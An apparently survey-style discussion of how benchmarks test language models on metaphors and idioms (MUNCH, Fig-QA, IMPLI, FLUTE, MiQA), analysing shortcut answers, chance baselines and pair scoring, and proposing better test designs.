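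A model can reject "quiet" without the metaphor if it has learned that bagpipes are loud. The irrelevant fact guards against this, because it is just as true as the best answer. Prystawski and colleagues hid the metaphor to test how well models could choose from the options alone. The larger of two GPT-3 models averaged 3.71 with the metaphor and 2.73 without it, compared with 2.5 for random choice. The options alone therefore helped a little, but the model needed the metaphor for most of its gain over chance. The smaller model averaged about 2.5 either way.

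Graded answers also make errors easier to interpret. For "Love is a flower", the smaller model wrote that a flower is beautiful, which is the relevant property, but then chose the irrelevant "Love is an emotion" over "Love is beautiful and grows". An average score hides these errors, because a model can average 3 by always choosing the second-best answer or by alternating between the best and the irrelevant one. A tester should report how often the model chooses each kind of answer.

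None of these four answers is a synonym of "newborn baby". "Delicate" is probably the closest to it in usage, so it may catch a model that matches words, but nobody designed it to. MUNCH's wrong answers were meant to catch such a model in every item.

### When the right word is also the closer one

Tong and colleagues tested that assumption with GloVe vectors learned from Wikipedia and news text. For 1,006 triples whose words all had vectors, they computed the cosine similarity of the metaphorical word to the apt word and to the inapt word, and of the apt and inapt words to each other. To their surprise, the apt word tended to be closer to the metaphorical word than the inapt word was. The apt and inapt words were the least similar pair.

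Tong and colleagues suggest the many conventional metaphors as the reason, but WordNet's vocabulary may also be a cause. In one item, the phrase is "extending the Government's borrowing power", and the choice is between "increasing" and "exserting". "Exsert" is a rare word, and rare words often have unreliable vectors that lie far from those of common words, so obscure wrong answers would lower the average similarity. They would also let a model use another shortcut, avoiding the strange word. The right answers are rarely strange because ordinary people wrote them to fill a gap in a sentence.

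This result undermines the main inference that MUNCH was built to support. Tong and colleagues intended consistent choice of the apt word to show full interpretation, and choice of the inapt word to show reliance on lexical similarity. Where the apt word is closer, the similarity rule also gives the right answer, so choosing that word doesn't rule out reliance on similarity. Choosing the inapt word on these items doesn't show such reliance either, because the inapt word is the less similar one, at least as GloVe measures it.

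It is hard to tell how many items have this flaw, because the published plot shows only how the similarities are distributed over the whole set. The share of items that the similarity rule gets right, *r*, depends on comparing the two words within each item, and is probably above one half. Tong and colleagues regard the wide overlap between the distributions as a sign that the dataset is reliable and challenging. The overlap does mean that no single cut-off separates apt words from inapt ones, but a model that follows the similarity rule doesn't need one, since it only has to pick the closer of two words.

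Owers and colleagues found the opposite for the verbs they compared. Similarity was negatively correlated with the human ratings for both GloVe and another standard kind of word vector, as well as for most of their density-matrix models.

A designer can repair such a set by sorting its items. For a metaphorical word *m*, compute

d = cos(m, inapt) − cos(m, apt)

If d is clearly positive, the similarity rule picks the wrong word and the item is shortcut-breaking. If d is clearly negative, the rule picks the right word. When d is near zero, a different set of vectors could change its sign, so leaving those items out is safer. The designer should then check the remaining items by repeating the calculation with a second set of vectors, or by showing the model only the three words and recording which candidate it picks. Only items for which the methods give the same result should be kept.

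With equal numbers of items with positive and negative d, always choosing the more similar word scores 50%, and so does always choosing the less similar one. Discarding every item with a negative d would leave a set in which the less similar word is always right, and a model trained on such items could learn that rule instead. The two groups should also be alike in novelty, part of speech and how common the candidate words are. Otherwise the items that break the shortcut may be harder simply because they contain rarer metaphors.

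Sorting the triples leaves fewer usable items. If r were 0.6, about 400 of the 1,006 triples would be shortcut-breaking, and a score near 50% on those would have a margin of error of about five points. A designer can avoid some of these losses. MUNCH has about two triples per sentence, often with different inapt words, so the designer can keep the triple whose inapt word is closest to the metaphorical word. If none is close enough, another synonym from the same literal sense may work.

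### What an accuracy of 25% means

In 2024 Tong and colleagues tested LLaMA-13B, LLaMA-30B and GPT-3.5, all now long outdated. They presented the candidates either as two words or as two sentences. The prompts either did not mention metaphor, said that the sentence contained one, or identified the metaphorical word. Averaged over three wordings of each prompt, accuracy ranged from 10% to 33%. In 14 of the 18 combinations of model and condition, it was below 25%, which Tong and colleagues give as the score for random guessing among four options. They concluded that the models had trouble telling the inapt words from the apt ones.

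Random guessing does score 25%, but the four answers are far from equally common, so other ways of ignoring the question score very differently.

| Strategy | Right on 1,072 items with one apt word | Right on 375 with none | Right on 45 with two | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always "both" | 0 | 0 | 45 | 3% |
| Always "neither" | 0 | 375 | 0 | 25% |
| A or B at random | 536 | 0 | 0 | 36% |
| Always the better word, never "both" or "neither" | 1,072 | 0 | 0 | 72% |

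A model that guesses between A and B therefore scores higher than one that guesses among all four answers. A model that can always tell which word is better can still lose 28 points if it never chooses the other two options. A model that answers "both" too often can score far below 25%, even if it distinguishes apt words from inapt ones quite well.

This is what happened with two of the three models. Tong and colleagues published the answer counts for each model's most successful prompt.

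| Right answer | Model's answer | LLaMA-13B | LLaMA-30B | GPT-3.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One apt word | The apt word | 667 | 462 | 373 |
| One apt word | The inapt word | 212 | 47 | 20 |
| One apt word | Both | 193 | 563 | 641 |
| One apt word | Neither | 0 | 0 | 38 |
| Neither | Neither | 0 | 0 | 101 |
| Neither | Both | 134 | 342 | 222 |
| Neither | One of the words | 241 | 33 | 52 |
| Both | Both | 10 | 32 | 38 |
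| Both | Anything else | 35 | 13 | 7 |

LLaMA-30B and GPT-3.5 answered "both" on more than 60% of all items. These two models and LLaMA-13B all scored much higher than they would have if the same mix of answers had been assigned to the items at random. GPT-3.5 scored 34%, compared with about 15% for random assignment. LLaMA-30B scored 33%, compared with 15%, and LLaMA-13B scored 45%, compared with 28%.

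The models were more accurate still when they picked a single word. On items with one apt word, GPT-3.5 picked a single word 393 times and was right 373 times, or 95%. LLaMA-30B was right 91% of the time and LLaMA-13B 76%. LLaMA-13B's score suggests that it could tell the two words apart, because a model that split its answers evenly between A and B without regard to the words would be right only half the time, however the correct answers were distributed. Tong and colleagues had concluded that it could not, because it answered A about as often as B.

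These percentages somewhat overstate the models' ability. They come from the best of 18 prompts for each model, and a model that often answers "both" has probably given single-word answers mostly on the easier items. The models could also have scored this well by following the similarity rule, if they chose a single word mainly where one was plainly closer and that word was usually the apt one. Sorting the 393 items by *d* would help settle whether they did.

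The counts do support part of the original conclusion, since LLaMA-30B hardly ever rejected both words when neither was apt. It answered "both" in 91% of those cases, compared with 71% of the cases where both words were apt. It may have compared the candidates with each other and answered "both" when neither stood out. That would make it fairly good at ranking two words but very poor at judging whether either was good enough. A designer can measure these abilities separately by having the model choose between two words in one test and accept or reject single words in another.

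The low scores with full sentences fit this account too. Tong and colleagues expected sentences to be easier, because the model would not have to insert the words itself. Yet when the prompt did not mention metaphor, accuracy was 13% to 17% with sentences, compared with 21% to 28% with words. The sentences average 26 words, and two versions that differ by only one word may both look like good enough paraphrases. Pointing out the metaphorical word raised LLaMA-30B's score with sentences from 14% to 27%.

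### Results from 2026

Tong's thesis repeats the 2024 results for the same three models. Deshpande and colleagues provide newer results for three small Qwen3 models with 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters. Their paper lists 1,492 multiple-choice items and 2,953 sentences for free paraphrase, the same numbers as the original dataset, and keeps its four answer options, so the items are almost certainly the same. The table gives accuracy in percent. The 2024 scores are averages over three wordings, and the Qwen3 scores come from a single wording.

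| Model | Two words, metaphor pointed out | Two sentences, metaphor not mentioned | Two sentences, metaphorical word marked |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-13B | 33 | 13 | 10 |
| LLaMA-30B | 21 | 14 | 27 |
| GPT-3.5 | 20 | 17 | 21 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 61 | 42 | 42 |
| Qwen3-4B | 54 | 50 | 55 |
| Qwen3-8B | 55 | 53 | 57 |

The improvement is large, but some of it may come from the instructions. The 2024 prompts didn't specify how many candidates were correct, with wording such as "Select words that can replace the highlighted word". The 2026 prompt for words first tells the model to choose which of two words best replaces the metaphorical one. "Both" and "neither" are still options, but that sentence steers the model towards A or B, one of which is the right answer to 72% of the questions. The Qwen3 models also reasoned at length before answering.

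A model that answers only A or B would score 36% by guessing and 72% by choosing the apt word in every item that has exactly one. If Qwen3-1.7B never used the other options, its score of 61% means that it chose the apt word in 85% of those items. If it got all 420 other items right, it chose the apt word in only 45% of the items with exactly one. The prompt's wording makes a figure near 85% more likely, but confirming this would require separate scores for the three kinds of item.

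This also makes the smallest model's lead on words easier to explain. It beat the 8-billion-parameter model by six points on words but lost to it by at least eleven on sentences. A small model that always chose A or B would have an advantage over a larger one that sometimes wrongly answered "both" or "neither". Sampling error is unlikely to explain a six-point gap on 1,492 items, although some items share a sentence, so the uncertainty is larger than it would be for 1,492 independent items.

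Deshpande and colleagues also trained the models on Codenames, a game in which one player gives a clue word and the other guesses which words on the board it refers to. The training covered only associations between words and included no metaphor task. Accuracy on MUNCH's word items then rose by 3.4 points for the 4-billion-parameter model and 1.6 for the largest, and fell by 0.3 for the smallest. The gains are small and were measured with one answer per item, so they could also be noise or a change in how often the models chose each option. A large gain would have suggested that word association is enough to do well on these items.

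All three Qwen3 models are far weaker than the leading models of 2026, so their scores are weak evidence of what the best systems can do. Ye and colleagues gave sentences from MUNCH to stronger models, but for different tasks. The multiple-choice items have been public since 2024, so current models may have been trained on them. Tong and colleagues advise checking for this before testing a model.

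### Free paraphrase and missing answers

In the other half of MUNCH, which has no prewritten wrong answers, the model replaces the metaphorical word with one of its own, and the tester compares that word with the crowd workers' suggestions. Tong and colleagues first obtained the model's ranking of possible tokens, which are words or parts of words. When a highly ranked token matched the beginning of a crowd worker's suggestion, they let the model complete the word and checked whether it matched the full suggestion.

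In one sentence, Madame says "firmly" that somebody must stop visiting a man. The workers offered "strongly", "solidly" and "sternly". GPT-3.5's five highest-ranked tokens were "res", "st", "em", "strong" and "author". The second became "sternly" and the fourth became "strongly", so the model's highest-ranked match with the workers' words was second.

Mean reciprocal rank, one of the measures, averages 1 divided by the rank of the best match. The "firmly" item contributes 1/2. Recall at five is the share of human answers that appear in the model's top five, which is two out of three here. For the ladder sentence, GPT-3.5 ranked "hierarchy" second and LLaMA-30B ranked it fifth, while LLaMA-13B ranked neither "hierarchy" nor "payroll" in its top ten.

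| Model | Mean reciprocal rank | Recall at five | Recall at ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-13B | 0.33 | 0.22 | 0.33 |
| LLaMA-30B | 0.47 | 0.28 | 0.40 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.54 | 0.32 | not available |

The ranking of the models is plausible, and the scores depended much less on the wording of the prompt than the multiple-choice scores did. The absolute values are harder to interpret because many good answers are missing from the lists. GPT-3.5's first choice for "firmly" began with "res" and was probably "resolutely". "Em" and "author" look like the beginnings of "emphatically" and "authoritatively". All three would be reasonable answers, but none received credit.

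Tong and colleagues sorted the unexpected answers they examined into four kinds. Some made no sense, as when GPT-3.5 replaced "line" in "number line" with "thus". Others ignored part of the context. Some had roughly the right meaning but broke the grammar, such as "concurred" for "shared" in "they all shared the emphasis". The last kind was a matter of preference. For a man someone had called "repulsive", the workers offered "revolting", "disgusting", "awful" and "grotesque", while two models answered "odious", which counts as an error even though it is a good paraphrase.

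The lists are short, about three and a half words on average, because only five people worked on each sentence. Before starting, workers had to paraphrase a practice sentence in which someone is about to "introduce" a concept. Tong and colleagues drew up a fuller list of 22 acceptable answers for that sentence. If other metaphorical words have a similar number, most good substitutes are missing from the lists.

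With a single reply per sentence, the Qwen3 models' recall before training rises with model size from 0.35 to 0.47. The closest figures for GPT-3.5 are its accuracies by genre, which range from 40% to 45% with its best prompt. By this measure Qwen3-8B is only slightly ahead of GPT-3.5, although it is far ahead on the multiple-choice items. Short answer lists could explain the small gap, since a better model may offer more good words that no worker wrote down. A tester can check this by having people judge a sample of the unlisted replies without knowing whether a model or a person wrote them.

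## Pairs of figurative sentences that differ by a word or phrase

MUNCH varies the substitute within a fixed sentence, but a designer can instead vary the sentence and keep the candidate answers fixed. Ye and colleagues give the example of "The computer is a race car" (it runs fast) and "The computer is a turtle" (it runs slow). If both sentences come with both readings as options, a model that always prefers "runs fast" gets only one right. The same is true of any rule that uses only what the two items share, such as the subject or the length of the options.

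Pairing also sets the options-only baseline at 50%. If the tester hides the sentences, the two items in a pair are identical, so a model that gives the same answer to both gets exactly one right, however strongly the wording of the options favours one reading.

### Winograd schemas and contrast sets

The format comes from the Winograd schema, which Hector Levesque, Ernest Davis and Leora Morgenstern proposed in 2012 as a test of machine understanding. In "The trophy doesn't fit in the suitcase because it's too big", "it" refers to the trophy. Changing "big" to "small" makes "it" refer to the suitcase. A program that always picks the subject of the sentence, or the noun closest to the pronoun, gets one of the two right.

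In 2020, Matt Gardner and colleagues extended the idea to existing benchmarks with what they called contrast sets. People who know a dataset well make small changes to a test item, usually ones that change the right answer, and a model passes only if it answers every version correctly. A minimal pair is the smallest contrast set. A larger one might add "The computer is a race car with no wheels", which mentions a race car but means that the computer is slow. Someone who guesses randomly between two options for each item passes a set of three 12.5% of the time.

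### Scoring by item and by pair

The table gives item accuracy, which counts each sentence separately, and pair accuracy for four imaginary models on items with two options.

| Model | Item accuracy | Pair accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Ignores the phrase that differs | 50% | 0% |
| Guesses at random | 50% | 25% |
| Interprets half the pairs, ignores the phrase in the rest | 75% | 50% |
| Interprets half the pairs, guesses the rest | 75% | 62.5% |

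A published item accuracy limits what the pair accuracy can be. If *a* is the accuracy on the first sentence of each pair and *b* is the accuracy on the second, pair accuracy is at most the smaller of the two and at least a + b − 1. Item accuracy is the average of *a* and *b*, so this lower limit equals twice the item accuracy minus 1. An item accuracy of 75% therefore allows a pair accuracy anywhere from 50% to 75%, and an item accuracy of 90% allows one from 80% to 90%.

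Pair scoring also has drawbacks. One mislabelled or ambiguous item makes its whole pair unreliable, so if 5% of items have the wrong answer marked as right, up to 10% of pairs are affected. Testers therefore need to score humans by pair as well as by item. They should also give the model the two sentences in separate prompts. If both appear in one prompt and it is clear that each reading belongs to one of them, a model that solves the easier sentence can get the other by elimination.

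### Creative comparisons with two endings

The largest figurative dataset of this kind is Fig-QA, which includes the plywood-and-oak sentences. Liu and colleagues recruited American workers through an online marketplace for small tasks and paid them $0.33 a pair. For each pair, the worker wrote a shared opening, two endings and a literal reading of each finished sentence. The researchers asked for rare or creative metaphors that other people could still understand easily, and showed three random words to help anyone short of ideas.

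Three of the researchers then removed sentences that were unreadable, were in the wrong format or made no sense, such as "He was resourceful like toilet paper". This left 10,256 of 13,324 sentences, including a test set of 1,146, or 573 pairs. About 68% of the test items depend on knowing the properties of everyday objects or animals. Another 17% depend on cultural knowledge, such as which version of *Cats* was a disaster.

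Liu and colleagues tested models with no training on Fig-QA by comparing the probabilities the models assigned to the two readings. GPT-2 scored 53.9% and the largest GPT-3 model scored 68.4%. Other models did much better after training on the dataset. The table gives accuracy in percent.

| Test-taker | By item | By pair |
|---|---|---|
| BERT, trained on Fig-QA | 85.7 | 70.6 |
| RoBERTa, trained on Fig-QA | 90.3 | 80.4 |
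| Ten volunteers, no training | 94.4 | 89.7 |

RoBERTa scored four points below the volunteers by item and nine points below by pair. It also needed a lot of training to get that close. *Large Language Model Displays Emergent Ability to Interpret Novel Literary Metaphors* (2023) points out that this training included 8,016 similar metaphors. The human pair score also needs careful interpretation, because each volunteer answered about 115 items from a shuffled test set and the two answers in a pair may often have come from different people.

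Liu and colleagues also report that the pair scores of the GPT models "plummeted", but these pair scores are inconsistent with the models' item scores. The GPT-3 model Curie scored 65.35% by item before training, so its pair score must be at least 30.7%, yet the published figure is 17.4%. After training, its item score was at least 79%, so its pair score must be at least 58%, but the published figure is 50%. The human and RoBERTa scores are consistent, except for a 0.2-point discrepancy for RoBERTa, which could arise because its item score averages five training runs and its pair score comes from one.

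There is better evidence that the GPT models neglected the endings. Liu and colleagues compared the probability a model assigned to a reading after the metaphor with the probability it assigned to the same reading alone. Before training on Fig-QA, the rank correlation between the two was 0.81 for GPT-2 and 0.74 for GPT-3, and the models often chose the same reading for both sentences of a pair. Training reduced the correlations to 0.68 and 0.42.

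They also reversed the task by fixing the reading and having the models choose the metaphor. Models can then no longer favor the more probable reading, but they can favor the more probable metaphor. Before training, Curie scored 65.4% on the original task and 58.5% on the reversed one. A model that scores well on both has overcome both preferences.

More recently, Sanchez-Bayona and Agerri tested seven open models released between 2023 and 2025 on another part of Fig-QA. The models judged one reading at a time, answering whether it followed from the sentence. With a prompt that explained the task step by step, scores ranged from 70.9% for Gemma 3 4B to 89.5% for Llama 3.3 70B, which was not trained on the dataset. Llama's score is close to RoBERTa's 90.3%, but judging a single reading may be harder than choosing between two, because the model has nothing to compare it with.

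Sanchez-Bayona and Agerri give no pair scores. In their version, each pair of sentences produces four judgements, because each sentence can be matched with either reading. Llama got about 230 of 2,188 judgements wrong. If each error fell in a different group of four, the model got 58% of the groups entirely right. If the errors clustered as tightly as possible, the figure would be 89%. Much stronger models exist now, and most of their item scores would probably be close to the maximum, so a score by pair or by group would be more useful for them than another item score.

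### Associations with the phrase that differs

Liu and colleagues argue that the Winograd format guards better against memorised word associations. This is true of associations with the words that both sentences in a pair share. One of their examples, "The girl was as bubbly as still water", means that she was bland. A model that matches "bubbly" with "vivacious" gets this wrong. If the other sentence in the pair compared her to champagne, the model would give the same answer to both and fail the pair.

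Pairing sentences does not remove associations with the words that differ. "Turtle" goes with "slow" and "race car" goes with "fast", so a model can match each ending with the reading more closely associated with it and get both items right without using the word "computer". Levesque and colleagues had warned designers of Winograd schemas about this, using the example of women who stopped taking pills because "they" were either pregnant or carcinogenic. A program can answer from the facts that only women can be pregnant and only pills can be carcinogenic, without considering why anyone stopped taking the pills.

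To understand the metaphor, a reader has to know that turtles are slow and also work out which property of a turtle applies. Ye and colleagues mention that turtles also live long, and a sentence comparing a family firm to a turtle might well mean that the firm is long-lived. In Fig-QA, both readings concern speed, so the reader doesn't have to work out which property applies.

To find out how well a model can score by association alone, a tester can show it only "race car" or "turtle" with the two readings. If it scores about as high as it does with full sentences, its score on the dataset is little evidence that it connects the ending with the subject. A designer can also write pairs in which the ending stays the same and the subject changes. If the two readings are "is a comfort" and "is no comfort", the first is right for "My brother is a rock" and the second for "The pillow is a rock".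 A model can't choose correctly from "rock" alone, and the usual association of pillows with comfort leads to the wrong answer. Such pairs are harder to write than Fig-QA's because the figurative word needs two figurative senses that fit the same two readings.

### Four options that share two meanings

Ye and colleagues tried to make Fig-QA harder by adding answer options. For "This blanket is as insulating as a wet tissue", the correct reading is "The blanket does not keep me warm". The opposite reading, "The blanket keeps me very warm", is correct for the other sentence in the pair. They generated two paraphrases of the opposite reading, "The blanket keeps me really cozy" and "The blanket makes me feel quite warm", and had models choose among all four.

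| Model | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Qwen-Turbo | 51.69% |
| GPT-4o | 50.92% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 50.89% |
| o3-mini | 50.85% |
| GPT-4 | 50.77% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 47.31% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 46.04% |

They describe these scores as near chance, but all seven models scored almost twice the 25% expected from guessing uniformly among the four options. A score near 50% is chance only for a model that first recognises the two meanings and then picks one of them at random. A model would also score 51% if it interpreted 35% of the sentences correctly and guessed uniformly on the rest, or if it interpreted 51% correctly and always chose the opposite meaning on the rest.

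A high score would have been hard to interpret too. Three of the options say the blanket is warm and one says it isn't, so a model could find the right answer by picking the odd one out, without reading the metaphor. The original pair didn't have this weakness, because both sentences used the same two readings. The four options can't be reused for the other sentence, because three of them would be right.

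The result shows that, as marked, the models chose the opposite of the intended meaning about half the time. That is hard to reconcile with the scores of 71% to 89% that Sanchez-Bayona and Agerri found on the same dataset with models of similar or weaker ability. Five quite different models also finished within one point of each other, which is odd. An error in the marking could explain both. If both sentences in each pair had the same options and the same marked answer, a model that interpreted every sentence correctly would score exactly 50%. There is no direct evidence of this error, but comparing a sample of answers with the key would show whether it happened.

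Ye and colleagues do not report the prompt, the number of items or which wrong options the models chose, so their result doesn't show that current models fail to interpret Fig-QA's metaphors. A fairer test would offer two paraphrases of each meaning, accept either paraphrase of the correct meaning, and use the same options for both sentences in a pair. Guessing would then get 50% of items and 25% of pairs right.

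### False hypotheses that stay close to the premise

The same principle can be applied to NLI pairs by keeping the figurative premise and changing the hypothesis. *IMPLI* (Stowe, Utama and Gurevych, 2022) does this for metaphors and idioms. Two graduate students in linguistics rewrote each figurative sentence literally to make an entailed hypothesis. They then wrote a non-entailed hypothesis that kept as many of the original words as possible. For example, "You must adhere to the rules" does not entail "You must adhere the rules to the wall".

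The dataset contains 1,831 hand-written pairs, of which 670 contain metaphors and the rest idioms. A semi-automatic method, which mostly replaced idioms with definitions, produced another 24,029 pairs. Some of the definitions were deliberately wrong but plausible to someone who had never heard the idiom, such as "tailor" for "man of the cloth". Annotators who checked samples agreed with the intended label for 88% to 97% of the pairs, depending on the type.

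Stowe and colleagues tested RoBERTa-large after training it on MultiNLI, the general NLI dataset.

| Type of pair | Entailed | Non-entailed |
|---|---|---|
| Metaphors, written by hand | 87.1% | 84.0% |
| Idioms, written by hand | 88.9% | 34.8% |
| Idioms, key words of the definition replaced by antonyms | – | 77.7% |
| Idioms, replaced by a wrong definition | – | 41.8% |
| Idioms used literally, replaced by the figurative definition | – | 53.6% |

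They did not score by pair, but the separate rates put bounds on the pair score. If those rates also hold for premises that have both kinds of hypothesis, the model got both right for 71% to 84% of the hand-written metaphors but only 24% to 35% of the idioms. Random guessing would get both right 25% of the time. Averaging the two idiom columns would give 62% and hide this poor result.

Stowe and colleagues attribute many of the errors to word overlap, since the model often accepted non-entailed hypotheses that were nearly identical to their premises. Overlap can't be the whole explanation, because the annotators had the same instruction to keep the original words when they wrote the metaphor items, and the model rejected 84% of those.

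A more likely reason for the difference is that many of the metaphor items are too easy. One non-entailed hypothesis changes "The gun kicked back into my shoulder" to "The mule kicked back into my shoulder". A model can reject it because a gun is not a mule, without interpreting "kicked". "You must adhere the rules to the wall" is a better test because it keeps the subject and the verb but uses the verb literally. Designers who use this method should check that each false hypothesis is false because of the figurative expression.

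Newer models do much better on the metaphor items. In Sanchez-Bayona and Agerri's tests, Qwen2.5-72B made about 33 errors on 668 of them. Even if every error was on a non-entailed hypothesis, the model rejected about 88% of the non-entailed hypotheses, so it can't have been accepting every hypothesis that repeated its premise. It could, however, have rejected many of the easy non-entailed ones without interpreting the metaphor.

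Chakrabarty, Saakyan and colleagues (2022), in *FLUTE*, make the same criticism of IMPLI and designed their own dataset so that each false item contradicts the figurative expression itself. GPT-3 drafted most of the literal sentences, and experts checked and edited them. FLUTE contains about 9,000 pairs covering sarcasm, simile, metaphor and idiom. In most pairs, the premise is literal and the hypothesis is figurative. For example, "He absorbed the knowledge or beliefs of his tribe" follows from "He mentally assimilated the knowledge or beliefs of his tribe", but contradicts "He utterly decimated his tribe's most deeply held beliefs."

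These two premises differ in far more than a word. Chakrabarty and colleagues chose this because they considered one-word edits trivial for large models, but it weakens the protection that minimal pairs give against shortcuts. The figurative sentence appears once with each label, so it can't reveal the answer, but the premises can if GPT-3 wrote contradictions in a recognisable style. "Utterly decimated" is stronger language than "mentally assimilated", and in one idiom pair the contradicting premise has a woman "doing absolutely nothing". If such wording is common in contradictions, a classifier given only the premises would score well above 50%.

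The sarcasm items have a more obvious weakness: a hypothesis that describes something as pleasant is very likely to be a contradiction, whatever the premise. This is because the items all start from literal sentences about negative experiences, such as neighbours who argue in a shared hallway. Workers made paraphrases sarcastic by changing a word or two, for example by replacing "so annoying" with "so pleasant".

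Each FLUTE pair also comes with a written explanation of its label. Chakrabarty and colleagues trained one copy of T5, a model with three billion parameters, on FLUTE and another on a much larger set of literal NLI pairs with explanations. Both models produced a label and an explanation for each pair. An automatic measure scored each explanation from 0 to 100 by its similarity to the reference explanation. The last column counts a label as correct only if the explanation scored above 60.

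| Type | Trained on literal pairs | Trained on FLUTE | Trained on FLUTE, with a good explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sarcasm | 60.6% | 91.6% | 56.2% |
| Simile | 61.2% | 62.8% | 30.4% |
| Metaphor | 81.8% | 73.3% | 23.7% |
| Idiom | 84.8% | 79.2% | 66.8% |

Training on FLUTE greatly improved accuracy on sarcasm, as one would expect if words like "pleasant" predict the label. It barely improved accuracy on similes and reduced it on metaphors and idioms. But people judged the FLUTE-trained model's explanations to be much better for all four types.

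Requiring an explanation is a sensible way to find right answers that a model reached for the wrong reason, but wording can distort the explanation score. The score averages two automatic measures. One of them, BERTScore, compares word vectors, and it often scored copied wording higher than a real summary of a news article. A sound explanation in unusual words may therefore score below 60, while a poor one that repeats the usual vocabulary may pass. So the drop from 73.3% to 23.7% on metaphors doesn't show how many right answers were lucky guesses.

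In Sanchez-Bayona and Agerri's tests, Qwen2.5-72B scored 87.5% on FLUTE's metaphor pairs without having to explain its answers. The test set has only 248 of these pairs, so the margin of error is about four points.

### Choosing between a literal and a figurative reading

*MiQA* (Comșa, Eisenschlos and Narayanan, 2022), a smaller dataset, pairs metaphors with literal uses of the same expression. It has 150 sets of four sentences, based on a published list of 100 basic metaphors. In one set, "I see what you mean" implies "I understand you", and "I see what you are pointing at" implies "My eyes are working well".

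Each set yields two questions. One gives the metaphor and asks which of the two implications follows from it, so the figurative choice is right. The other gives the literal implication, "My eyes are working well", and asks which of the two statements implies it, so the literal choice is right. A model that always chooses the literal sentence, or always the figurative one, gets one question right in every set and scores 50%.

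Small models scored close to 50%. With no worked examples, the largest model, PaLM-540B, scored 89.7% on the first kind of question and 71.3% on the second, so it got both right in 61% to 71% of the sets. With five examples, the largest GPT-3 model scored 98.7% and 95.7%, close to the human scores of 99.6% and 96.4%, so even in 2022 the dataset had little room left to separate strong models. When Comșa and colleagues hid the choices or replaced the question with an unrelated one, PaLM-540B scored between 43% and 59%, so a simple preference for one kind of sentence probably doesn't explain its higher scores.

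Word association can still help a model. "Mean" is associated with "understand" and "pointing" with "eyes", so a model may match those words and ignore "see". All the metaphors are also conventional, and most will have appeared many times in the models' training data.

### Comparing word probabilities

Researchers who study grammar often test models on minimal pairs by comparing the surprisal of two sentences or endings rather than asking the models questions. Surprisal is the negative logarithm of the probability that a model assigns to a word, so improbable words have high surprisal. *Extending Minimal Pairs with Ordinal Surprisal Curves and Entropy Across Applied Domains* (Katz, 2026) applied this method to 30 pairs of figurative and literal passages.

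In one pair, the figurative passage describes words that "hung in the air" between two people who were afraid to grab them. In the literal passage, a banner hung in the air, and the people were afraid of tearing it. The prompt described a scale from 1 (completely literal) to 5 (highly metaphorical) and stopped just before the rating. Katz took the number with the lowest surprisal as the model's rating and counted a pair as correct if the figurative passage received the higher rating. The four models came from the Qwen2.5 family, and the table averages their scores over a short and a long definition of figurative language.

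| Model | Five-point scale | Nine-point scale |
|---|---|---|
| 3B, instruction-trained | 66.7% | 60.0% |
| 7B, instruction-trained | 80.0% | 90.0% |
| 14B, instruction-trained | 66.7% | 68.3% |
| 14B, before instruction training | 95.0% | 70.0% |

Katz compares these scores with a chance level of 50%, but equal ratings count as failures. Two random ratings on the five-point scale are equal a fifth of the time, so chance is 40% on that scale and 44% on the nine-point scale. Most of the scores are well above chance. They also depend heavily on the scale, since the model that did best on the five-point scale scored 25 percentage points lower on the nine-point scale. With 30 pairs, a score of 67% has a margin of error of about 17 percentage points.

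The experiment measures whether a model can detect figurative language. A model could rate the passage about words as highly metaphorical without being able to explain what it means for words to hang in the air. The passages also differ by more than a phrase. The literal one mentions wires and delicate fabric, and these concrete nouns alone may lower the rating.

The same probabilities could test interpretation if the tester used them on pairs like Fig-QA's. For the computer sentences, the quantity to compute is

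[log P(fast | race car) − log P(slow | race car)] − [log P(fast | turtle) − log P(slow | turtle)]

A general preference for "fast" adds the same amount to both brackets, so it cancels out. The difference therefore measures the effect of changing "race car" to "turtle", and it is positive if the change moves the model towards "slow". Suppose a model gives "fast" a probability of 0.9 after "race car" and 0.6 after "turtle", with "slow" taking the rest. It answers "fast" both times and fails the pair, but the difference is about 1.8, so the ending did affect its probabilities. A model that ignored the ending would also fail the pair, but its difference would be zero. Pair accuracy doesn't distinguish these two models, so a tester who has access to the probabilities should report both measures.

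## Idioms: one phrase with a literal and a figurative use

A reader has to work out two comparisons to tell "The computer is a race car" from "The computer is a turtle". An idiom requires less interpretation because the phrase as a whole has a set meaning. A model can store "up in the air" as "undecided", the way a person learns a new word. If it defines the phrase correctly, it may just be recalling that definition, which is right whenever the phrase has its usual sense.

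The remedy is to keep the phrase and change the context. In "The kite was still up in the air at noon", the idiom's stock definition is wrong. A dataset needs many such sentences, or a classifier can answer from the phrase alone, as BERT did on the PIE idioms. Word matching is still a risk, because "up" and "air" suggest the sky whether the sentence is about kites or plans.

### One idiom, three tests

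Three short questions about "up in the air" separate these possibilities. The first two have the same answer options, "undecided" and "high in the sky".

| Test | Item | Right answer |
|---|---|---|
| Definition | What does the idiom "up in the air" mean? (no sentence) | undecided |
| Literal context | The kite was still up in the air at noon. | high in the sky |
| Word-by-word synonym | Our plans are up in the air. Does "Our plans are high in the sky" mean the same? | no |

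Each way of answering leaves its own pattern.

| Model | Definition | Literal context | Word-by-word synonym |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recalls the definition and ignores the sentence | right | wrong | right |
| Matches words | wrong | right | wrong |
| Knows the idiom and interprets the sentence | right | right | right |
| Interprets the sentence but has never met the idiom | a guess | right | probably right |

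The last two tests are both needed, because a model that only matches words passes the literal-context test but fails the synonym test, and a model that only recalls definitions does the reverse. A figurative sentence with the same two options would add little, since recalling the definition gives the right answer there too.

Three right answers don't prove that a model interpreted the phrase, because it can guess them, so the tester needs many idioms. A model could also connect "kite" with "sky" without considering how the phrase is used. "The date of the kite festival is up in the air" would expose this, because it mentions a kite but the answer is "undecided". A designer should put flying things into some of the figurative sentences and meetings or decisions into some of the literal ones.

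### Noun compounds and their synonyms

Researchers have mostly applied the word-by-word synonym test to noun compounds, two-word phrases such as "grey matter" and "eager beaver". Marcos Garcia and colleagues built a set of such tests in 2021. According to *Idioms, Probing and Dangerous Things* (2023), their results showed that models whose vectors depend on context may detect idiomatic use but miss that the words in an idiomatic compound cannot easily be replaced with synonyms. *Investigating Idiomaticity in Word Representations* (He, Garcia and colleagues, 2024) extended the tests with more substitutes, measures and models.

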